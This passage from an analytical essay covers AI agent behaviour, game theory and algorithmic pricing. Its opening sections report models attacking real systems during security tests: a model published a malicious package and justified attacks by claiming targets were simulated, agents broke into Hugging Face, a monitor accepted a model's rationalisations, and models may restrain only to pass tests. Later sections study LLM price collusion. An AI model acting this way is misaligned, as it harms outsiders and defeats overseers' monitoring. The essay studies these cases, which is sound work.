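A simpler possibility is that Mythos 5 cared about avoiding harm to people but cared more about finishing the task. In the formula, h is then smaller than g, and no value of p will stop the attack. Early versions of a previous model, Mythos Preview, showed some evidence of a similar conflict. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an internal representation of guilt and shame was active in low-stakes tests, but the model did the forbidden thing anyway. This explanation fits less well with the replays, where only 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model, came with any explicit reasoning about harm. We might expect an agent that was weighing harm against progress to mention harm more often, unless it does the weighing without writing it down.

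The model's answers might also have little to do with how it acts. Developers train models to give sensible answers to questions about right and wrong, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks, though they would need details of Anthropic's training to check. Such a mismatch would resemble the gap between how bad models rate a wrong diagnosis and how bad their decisions imply it is. But the answers can't be completely separate from the task, because they changed as the attack went on.

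Or perhaps Mythos 5 has no stable preference about harming outsiders. Its behaviour looks stable, though, since it continued in every replay with 16 clarifications. Models' statements are less stable. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that a real person would be harmed. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

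These readings lead to different predictions. If the task outweighs the harm, making the flag less important should reduce the attacks. If the model doesn't apply its judgement about harm during long tasks, making it answer the question about harm immediately before it acts should help. If the model is fitting its beliefs to its plan, that question might just produce another bad argument that the maintainer is simulated. AISI's experiments don't test these interventions directly.

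### Four earlier incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its models gained access to real systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it on. In July, the company had said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. It later concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

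In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In replays, clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This fits an agent whose belief that the target is real changes its actions only when it is nearly certain. If g is 9 and h is 10, for example, the agent attacks until it is at least 90% sure that the target is real. But Mythos 5 repeatedly remarked that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which suggests that it wasn't trying very hard to find out.

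Anthropic tested whether the model had been unable to recognize evidence that the system was real. It showed each piece of output from the incident, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to take the output as evidence of a real system than the copy that carried out the attack had been. The model was able to recognize such evidence, so something about being in the middle of the task must have affected how it interpreted the output.

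The belief-and-desire explanation fit an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, better. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the attack with clues that nobody had authorised it, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, which suggests that a false belief about permission was part of the cause.

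In another incident, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and decided that it was using a replica of the whole internet. It eventually realised its mistake and immediately stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the model, it continued the attack most of the time. Anyone who saw only the first run would have concluded that the model stopped because its belief had changed. That change may have made it more likely to stop, but one run couldn't show how much.

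### Models that hold back for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common such attacks are. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reasons stated in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
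|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, so a model fitted only to how often they delivered an attack would treat them alike. The reasons they gave suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles disappeared, while Opus 5.5 would not. This prediction is useful if the reasons are accurate, but they were often mixed and hard to classify. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' results were fabricated.

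A less flattering explanation for the newer Claude models' restraint is that they wanted to pass a test. They often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that refrains because it cares about outsiders and one that refrains because it wants to pass will behave identically in every test they recognise. Replays will therefore reveal less about motives as models get better at recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's measurements from inside the later model Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The company gave little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or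 in which direction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Many goals can fit the same behaviour. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the break-in for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The agents might have wanted to steal the answers to the evaluation or to learn how it was scored, and either motive would explain what they did.

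In their August report, the investigators examined the agents' reasoning and collaboration as well as their behaviour. The break-in alone could hardly reveal which motive the agents had, because the two motives differ mainly in what they lead an agent to look for and do next. An agent that wants answers has little reason to keep studying the grading rules once it has found an answer key, while one that wants to understand the scoring may ignore the key. Messages between agents can also help distinguish the motives. If one agent asks the others to look for grading rules, the request describes the group's aims and also affects how the group acts.

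### Written reasoning as a record

Many of these conclusions depend on the reasoning that models write before they act. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how complete this reasoning is by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic cites a 2026 study by Betley and colleagues, along with its own tests of Mythos 5, as further evidence that models leave out some of what affects their decisions.

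A model can answer an easy question without writing down what influenced its answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. An attack that takes hours is such a task. Mythos 5 needed its notes to continue, so we can probably trust them about which steps it planned and which had failed.

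However, the attack may not have depended on Mythos 5's statements that the maintainer was simulated. In AISI's replays, the model continued the attack after researchers removed the word "personas" from the summary and added 16 statements to the contrary. If the decision to attack had required this belief, attacks should have become less common, unless the model formed the belief again each time. It often did state the belief again, so we can't tell from the replays whether it attacked because of those statements or wrote them to justify an attack it would have made anyway. Researchers could test this by deleting or reversing such statements as the model writes them and seeing whether the attacks stop.

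When Anthropic examined the network's internals in its earlier incidents, it found weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with the model's internal state or expressed more confidence than that state supported. The model was also more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Even a faithful record of a model's reasoning can mislead a reader who accepts its conclusions. Anthropic had another AI system look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in the models' written reasoning from the incidents. That system caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

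## Pricing algorithms: collusion with and without strategic reasoning

Two sellers may both keep their prices high because a price cut would start a price war, or because their software never discovered that a price cut would increase profit. Customers pay the same either way, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about what will happen if somebody changes the software.

Suppose two petrol stations set their prices once a week. If both charge a high price, each earns 10. If both charge a low price, each earns 4. If only one charges the low price, it earns 16 and the other earns nothing. In a single week, the low price earns more whatever the other station does, so the only Nash equilibrium is the competitive outcome, in which both charge the low price.

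But the stations compete every week, with no known end date. Each could charge the high price until somebody cuts, and the low price forever after. Let δ be the weight a station puts on profit a week from now compared with the same profit today. If both keep to the high price, each expects

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ).

A station that cuts its price gets 16 once and 4 in every later week:

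16 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 16 + 4δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both values by 1 − δ, holding back is at least as good as cutting if 10 ≥ 16 − 12δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. When δ is 0.6, holding back is worth 25 and cutting is worth 22. When δ is 0.4, holding back is worth 16.7 and cutting is worth 18.7. The threat is believable because the low price is the best response to a rival who charges it.

So sellers who care enough about the future can keep prices high without talking to each other. But charging the low price every week is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is, and patient sellers can sustain many pricing patterns in between. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, therefore call repeated-game theory "an existence theory, not a selection theory".

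### Programs that learnt to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market for two slightly different products. Each program chose among 15 prices and saw only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and the program kept an estimate of long-run profit for every price in each of them. It began by choosing at random and gradually came to choose the price with the highest estimate. After each period it updated one number:

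new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones. Suppose a petrol station uses such a program with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.6, and its estimate for the high price is 20. It charges the high price, earns 10, and reaches a situation where its best estimate is 25. The new estimate is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (10 + 0.6 × 25) = 20.75.

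If the program tries a price cut instead, it earns 16. But if the rival usually responds with low prices, the best estimate in the next situation might be only 10. The estimate for cutting then moves toward 16 + 0.6 × 10 = 22, while the estimate for the high price moves toward 25. These match the two figures from the theory, although nothing in the program represents a rival or a threat. The program treats the rival's last price like any other fact about its situation, such as the weather.

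Calvano's programs set prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what a monopolist owning both firms would earn, their profits averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on how the programs learnt and experimented. Their behaviour usually took hundreds of thousands of periods to stabilise.

To test why neither program cut its price, the researchers then forced one to do so for a single period and let both carry on as they had learnt. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, when competitive prices were about 1.47. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its long-run profit.

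The equilibrium explains why a price cut isn't profitable once a pair has settled. In about half of 1,000 representative sessions, both programs played best responses to each other, and in the rest they usually came close. The theory also correctly predicts that impatience lowers prices. When the researchers reduced δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the average fell from 85% to 16% on their scale, and as much as 12% could be due to the limited choice of prices. The average rose slightly when they reduced δ further, probably because δ also affects how fast these programs learn.

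The equilibrium explains less about how the programs reached it. Unlike the petrol stations, none of them learnt to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues think this is because the programs keep experimenting, which would soon have set off a price war that neither could easily end. When the researchers matched programs with new partners, average profits dropped from 85% to about 20% on the scale, then recovered as the programs learnt again. Someone who knew only the payoffs and δ could not have predicted that drop, because the old and new partners were all competent profit-seekers in the same market.

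### High prices from linked mistakes

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that programs can also reach high prices without punishing anyone. Suppose the petrol stations use programs that store no past prices and take only this week's profit into account. Each program estimates the profit from the high price and from the low price, and updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged. It usually charges the price with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other.

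While both programs charge the high price, each earns 10. Occasionally one tries the low price and earns 16, which raises its estimate of what the low price earns. Eventually that estimate exceeds its estimate for the high price, and the program switches. Its rival now earns nothing from the high price and soon switches too.

Suppose both programs now have an estimate of 11 for the low price and 9 for the high price, with a learning rate of 0.1. They now earn 4 a week, so their estimates for the low price fall to 10.3, 9.67, 9.10 and 8.59. Their estimates for the high price stay at 9 because neither is charging it. After four weeks, the high price has the higher estimate in both programs, so they return to it together and earn 10 again. Two successful experiments with the low price would be enough to restart the cycle.

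The estimate of 9 is wrong because it reflects what the high price earned while the rival was also charging it. A program that charges the high price now, while its rival charges a low one, earns nothing. But both programs make this mistake at about the same time, so returning to the high price seems to work. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

Now suppose each program updates both estimates every week, using what the price it didn't charge would have earned against the rival's actual price. The payoffs and the sellers' desire for profit are unchanged. While both programs charge the low price, the estimate for the high price falls from 9 to 8.1, then 7.3, and continues toward 0. The estimate for the low price never falls below the estimate for the high price, so both programs keep charging the low price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that this kind of coupling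 disappears if programs update all their estimates at the same speed.

Other faults in learning can have similar results. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin traced seemingly collusive prices to programs that experimented too little, rather than to clever strategies. Researchers call collusion "genuine" if punishment sustains it, and "spurious" if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which each firm estimates demand from its own past prices and sales and ignores its rivals. If two such firms happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers and may conclude that its customers don't care much about price. It then has a reason to raise its price again.

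Forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, helps tell the two kinds of collusion apart. The cut should be unprofitable if punishment sustains the high prices, but profitable if the programs have simply overlooked it.

### One market, seven learning rules

The comparison by Bichler and colleagues directly tests whether a model of sellers can ignore how those sellers decide. They paired seven learning programs in every combination, including with copies of themselves, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. The costs, customers and available prices were the same throughout. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB had reached competitive prices. When UCB played a copy of itself, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

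UCB chooses the price with the highest sum of average profit so far and a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried. Banchio and Mantegazza cite earlier work by Hansen, Misra and Pai, in which UCB programs kept prices high because their experiments were coordinated. If two sellers always try the same price at the same time, neither finds out what it would earn by undercutting the other.

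A single-round model of the market predicts competitive prices, which is right for most of these pairs but badly wrong for two copies of UCB. A repeated-game model allows either result, so it can't be used to predict which pairs will end up with high prices. Knowing that a program explicitly maximises long-run reward isn't enough either, since PPO, a reinforcement learning method that does so, reached competitive prices in five of its seven pairings. To predict the price in this market, one has to know the learning rule or watch the particular pair play.

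### Language models and the fear of price wars

Language models need no long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. Each copy received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

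The researchers tried two versions of the instructions. In one, they added that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but were clearly higher with the first, where profits came close to a monopolist's. With the second, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The reminder about undercutting added no new information, since models with either version answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether a lower price sells more.

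Models with the first instructions also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such remarks affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods in the finished runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and deleted its other notes. The next price was 0.039 higher on average. When they used sentences about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower, so deleting the notes cannot by itself explain both changes. The content of the plans did affect the model's prices, but only by about 5% of a monopolist's markup.

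This is some evidence for strategic reasoning, because in the theory the expectation of retaliation keeps prices high. But the actual retaliation was mild. When a rival lowered its price by 10 cents, a model with the first instructions set a price about one cent lower on average in the next period, and a model with the second set one about a fifth of a cent lower. Large cuts may have met a stronger response that the average hides. If they didn't, the models expected a price war more than their rivals' behaviour justified, whereas in an equilibrium their expectations would be correct.

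Fish and colleagues also told models that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In the theory, enough impatience makes collusion impossible. Yet prices hardly changed, averaging 1.685 instead of 1.689, and the models wrote about price wars more often than they did without the instruction. This doesn't cleanly refute the theory, because the instruction didn't say how strongly to prefer early profit. In Calvano's version of the market, sellers who punish forever can sustain high prices if the discount factor δ is above about 0.4, so a seller with a mild preference for early profit could still collude. The result does suggest that a one-sentence description can't set a language model's patience.

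Similar results have appeared with a newer model and with decisions about quantity instead of price. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first instructions, and prices averaged 1.79. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that models divided the markets between them when they chose how much of several goods to produce.

### One model in two set-ups

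Bichler and colleagues also varied how a seller uses a language model. In one setup, the model sets a price every period after reading the full record of both sellers' recent prices. In the other, it receives a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, gives a probability for each price on a list. When two copies of the model competed, customers kept 15% of the gains from trade in the first setup and 95% in the second.

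In a related market, the researchers changed parts of the set-up one at a time. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history each cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. These two reductions are weaker evidence against neutrality than the comparison of learning programs, because a rational-choice model can include what a seller sees in its description of the game. The effect of the wording in Fish's instructions is harder for such a model to explain, because the wording changed neither the payoffs nor what the sellers could observe.

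In the first set-up, 94% of the models' notes discussed the rival in terms such as avoiding price wars or keeping prices up, compared with 34% in the second. Bichler and colleagues could imitate the second kind of seller with a simple rule that doesn't represent the rival. The rule mostly repeats its previous probabilities, shifts them toward prices that have recently been profitable, and shifts less readily toward higher prices. On average, its final prices were within 0.02 of the language model's, in a market where competitive prices were about 0.11 and the maximum was 0.36. The rule doesn't explain the high prices in the first set-up, so explaining how even a single language model sets prices takes more than one account.

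*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies pair identical or nearly identical agents. In one run with mixed set-ups, Bichler and colleagues found that one model charged the maximum price in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival matched that price two thirds of the time, undercut it by one step otherwise, and so took 66% of the profit. The first model never retaliated in those periods, yet prices stayed close to the monopoly level. This was only one run, but inferring a threat of punishment from its high prices would have been wrong.

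### Outcome, agreement and intent in US law

Competition authorities have to decide which of these cases are illegal. Daniel Glad's speech *Old Crime, New Code* (May 2026) sets out the approach of the US Justice Department, where he leads criminal antitrust enforcement. The criminal law applies to agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, so high prices alone are not enough for a criminal case.

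Many recent cases involve competitors who use the same pricing software. Glad compares this to a wheel, with the software as the hub and the sellers as the spokes. The decisive question is whether there is also a rim, an agreement among the sellers themselves. In December 2024 a court in Seattle allowed a case against the software company Yardi to proceed, but courts dismissed two cases about hotel prices, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged such an agreement. If the sellers did have an agreement, courts can apply the "per se" rule, which condemns it without a detailed study of its market effects. According to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*, the department argued in March 2025 that this rule can cover competitors who jointly use a pricing algorithm even if they don't always use it in the same way.

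The department's settlement with RealPage, which supplies software for setting rents, restricts the information the company may use and report. Since November 2025 the company may use only rental data at least twelve months old, and it may not report rents for areas smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor checks its compliance. The settlement doesn't ban the software or algorithmic pricing in general.

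Glad places intent with the people who decide to contribute to a system and rely on it. What they knew and how they acted on it matter even if an AI agent carried out the scheme. On this approach, a program that reasons about price wars has the same legal position as one that reaches high prices without such reasoning, unless people have agreed to use them to avoid competing. Two firms whose separate programs learn from public information to charge high prices, as in Calvano's experiment, may have made no agreement.

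Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude and is told that it wouldn't. The merchant could then use it in good faith and still end up charging collusive prices. Glad, however, says that a firm doesn't have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works, and that "the model did it" is no answer. How far criminal liability extends is still uncertain because no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*.

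## Players whose programs can be read or predicted

The programs in Calvano's pricing experiment could react only to prices their rival had already charged. Software agents can also read another agent's code, or predict its next choice by running a copy. Others can then respond to an agent's program as well as to its behaviour, so the way it decides can affect its payoff before it acts. This is the hardest case for a rational-choice model that is meant to be neutral about how agents decide.

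### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle known as Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor put the $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

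Evidential decision theory evaluates each option using the probabilities given that the agent takes it. An agent who takes one box has a 99% chance of finding the million, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. For an agent who takes both, it is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The theory recommends taking one box, and does so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

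Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects, and the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. If the opaque box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Causal theorists accept that an agent who takes both will probably leave with only $1,000. They reply that the opaque box was probably empty, in which case the agent would have left with nothing by taking it alone.

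Philosophers still disagree about who is right. *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* argues that causal theory leads agents to give money away voluntarily in some situations. Suppose a seller offers two closed boxes at $4 each, and a customer may buy at most one. The seller has put $10 in each box, except for any box she expected this customer to buy. At most one box is empty, so the customer must think that at least one of them has a 50% chance or better of being full. Causal theory recommends buying that box, because its expected value is at least $5. But if the seller predicts purchases correctly 80% of the time, buyers get only $2 on average for their $4.

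Two agents who both want money and trust the predictor could still choose differently in Newcomb's problem. A model that contains only their preferences and beliefs does not predict their choices until somebody specifies which kind of expected value they maximise.

Few people will ever meet such a predictor, but Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that an AI agent may well have to deal with a copy of itself, because people copy software all the time. They consider a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so causal theory recommends it even against a copy. Evidential theory recommends cooperating with an exact copy, because the copy will make the same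 choice, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. If the other player is only similar and makes the same choice with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and q + 4(1 − q) for defecting, so evidential theory recommends cooperating when q is above two thirds.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third theory, under which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If the predictor computes the same function, the best output is "one box". To apply this theory to an AI agent, a modeller has to know which other systems compute the same function as the agent, and a list of the agent's preferences and beliefs doesn't include this information.

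### What it means to follow a theory

A program that contains only the line "in Newcomb's problem, take one box" makes the choice that evidential decision theory recommends, without calculating anything. Saying that the program follows evidential decision theory therefore describes its choices correctly, but not its procedure. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) shows that an agent that does calculate can also behave as if it used a different theory from its own.

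As a simple model of reinforcement learning, he considers an agent that picks the action with the highest expected score from an overseer. The score is the overseer's estimate of how much money the agent has made. The agent uses one theory to choose the action, and the overseer may use another to estimate the money.

Suppose the overseer counts the money before giving a score. The score then depends on what was in the boxes, so a causal agent takes both and an evidential agent takes only one, whichever decision theory the overseer follows.

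Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a score of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Since the agent's choice causes the score, even a causal agent takes one box. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty gives 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both, so even an evidential agent takes both.

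Under an evidential overseer who never sees the money, a causal agent and an evidential agent make the same choice. If the overseer starts counting the money and both agents know this, the causal agent will switch to taking both boxes, while the evidential agent won't. An observer could predict which agent would switch by knowing how each one calculates, but not from a record of their earlier choices alone.

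Oesterheld's proof covers single decisions by agents that already have a model of the world and use either causal or evidential decision theory. It doesn't show which theory real learning algorithms match. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which a form of Q-learning behaves more like causal theory, and work in which other learning methods behave like evidential theory.

### Cooperation between identical programs

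Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without evidential theory or the repeated play that sustained high prices between Calvano's programs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines that each player submits a program to play a single round. A program is a file that other programs can read, so a player can submit one, here called Twin, that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

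If both players submit Twin, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, Twin defects, and that player gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so both submitting Twin is an equilibrium. More generally, Tennenholtz proves that in any game, programs that compare texts can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others were trying to hurt them.

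Twin is fragile because it compares the text of the two programs. If one player adds a comment or renames a variable, the programs defect against each other, although nothing important about either has changed.

Even two programs with the same policy can get different results. Another program, Fan, contains a stored copy of Twin's text and cooperates only if the other program's text matches that copy. Twin and Fan have the same policy, since both cooperate with Twin and defect against every other program. But Twin gets 3 against a copy of itself, while Fan gets 0 against Twin, because Fan cooperates and Twin defects when the other program's text differs from its own.

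The two warehouse robots also share a policy, but the difference between them mattered only if somebody changed their programs. Here, a complete description of each program's choices doesn't determine how well it will do, even though nobody changes the programs.

### Running or analysing the other program

Cooperation is less fragile if programs respond to what other programs do. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually ends because each simulation has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately. Each program further up the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects against this program gets an expected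 payoff of only 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, stress that a program that simulates its opponent treats two programs alike if they act alike. Twin and Fan would both defect against it, so they would get the same response. Simulation becomes difficult with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, each of which usually runs two simulations of its own, and the process may never end. If a program simulates only one opponent and sees it defect, it can't tell whether that opponent defected unprovoked or was punishing the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all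 the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Without that shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

Another method is to look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. A program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for such a proof up to some maximum length. It cooperates only if it finds one, so no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

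Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Löb's theorem says that if a suitable proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, each copy will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this from the code, so by the limited-length version of the theorem it can prove P. Both copies then find the proof and cooperate.

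DupocBot's choice depends on how easy its opponent's program is to analyse, though not on comments or variable names. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar difficulty with a very short program. The program searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot, so the program cooperates. But DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove, within its own length limit, that the search fails, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but it may defect against this one, which makes the same choice but is harder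 to reason about.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models playing such games wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

### Seeing only part of a program

An agent often won't know its opponent's exact code. It may know only that both come from the same company, or how the opponent responded to some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities over the programs it might be facing.

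Reading programs provably makes no difference if players can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can then defect as in the ordinary game, by submitting a program that looks cooperative. Leaving aside random choices of program, the possible outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the original game. A modeller can ignore how the programs work in this case, because no opponent can respond to it. Testing a program on a fixed set of inputs isn't enough to prevent such deception if the program can recognise the tests, a problem that also affected AISI's replays of attacks by language models.

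Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight simple programs in which successful programs became more common. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that a signal removed. Programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident of facing a program they would cooperate with. Under this rule, at a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Such a sharp threshold may not appear elsewhere, because it depends partly on an assumption about matches whose results nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, there is no single threshold, although high transparency still allows full cooperation.

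### When computation has a cost

A procedure can affect payoffs even if nobody else sees it, because it takes time or memory. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, describe a bet on whether a large number is prime. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer wins $1. Standard game theory treats computation as free, so the best choice is always to work out the answer. But if the number is so large that working it out costs more than a dollar, it's better to decline.

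In Halpern and Pass's model, players choose machines instead of actions, and each player's utility depends on what the machines do and how much computation they use. This can explain some behaviour that the standard theory doesn't, such as why people in experiments often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds. The standard theory predicts defection throughout, because players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

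Suppose both players use tit for tat for 50 rounds, and a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 in that round. Payoffs count for 10% less with each round, so at the start a gain of 2 in the last round is worth about 0.01. A program has to count the rounds to know when to defect, and this takes memory that tit for tat doesn't need. If using that memory reduces the player's payoff by more than 0.01, defecting in the last round isn't worthwhile. Defecting earlier provokes retaliation, so both players do best by keeping to tit for tat.

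Lowering a player's utility for using computation can also remove an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. If randomising lowers utility more than playing a fixed move does, some fixed move is always a better reply than randomising. But a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat, so no pair of machines is an equilibrium.

A modeller who chooses the costs freely can explain any behaviour, just as a utility function copied from the twitching robot's program fits its twitches. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this and answer that people do stick with poor strategies because switching takes effort. This is plausible, but it doesn't stop anyone from inventing a convenient cost. Their better suggestion, for the repeated game, is that an experimenter could show players how many rounds remain and see whether they cooperate less.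 With software, the experimenter can also measure the time and memory directly.

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, model AI players with limited computing power. Each player commits in advance to an endlessly repeating pattern of moves, and a more powerful player uses a longer pattern. In every game with two players and finitely many moves, the players can approach an equilibrium as their power grows large if their patterns always differ slightly in length, but they may fail to do so if the lengths are identical.

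Matching Pennies shows why. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. Suppose each player repeats a fixed pattern of moves. If both patterns are 100 moves long, the first player can copy the second's pattern and win every round. The second can then reverse the pattern and win every round, so they never settle on a pair of patterns. If one pattern has 100 moves and the other 101, each move in one is eventually paired with each move in the other equally often. Copying no longer works, and both players do about as well as possible by showing heads half the time.

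This result holds only if players use all their power. If they may use shorter patterns, Matching Pennies has no equilibrium, because the more powerful player can always adopt the other's pattern length, and the other can then reverse the pattern. Li and Deng call this failure to settle "trade", although nobody exchanges anything in the model. Their result shows that whether players with the same preferences and the same knowledge of the game reach an equilibrium can depend on how they compute.

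### Making the program the move

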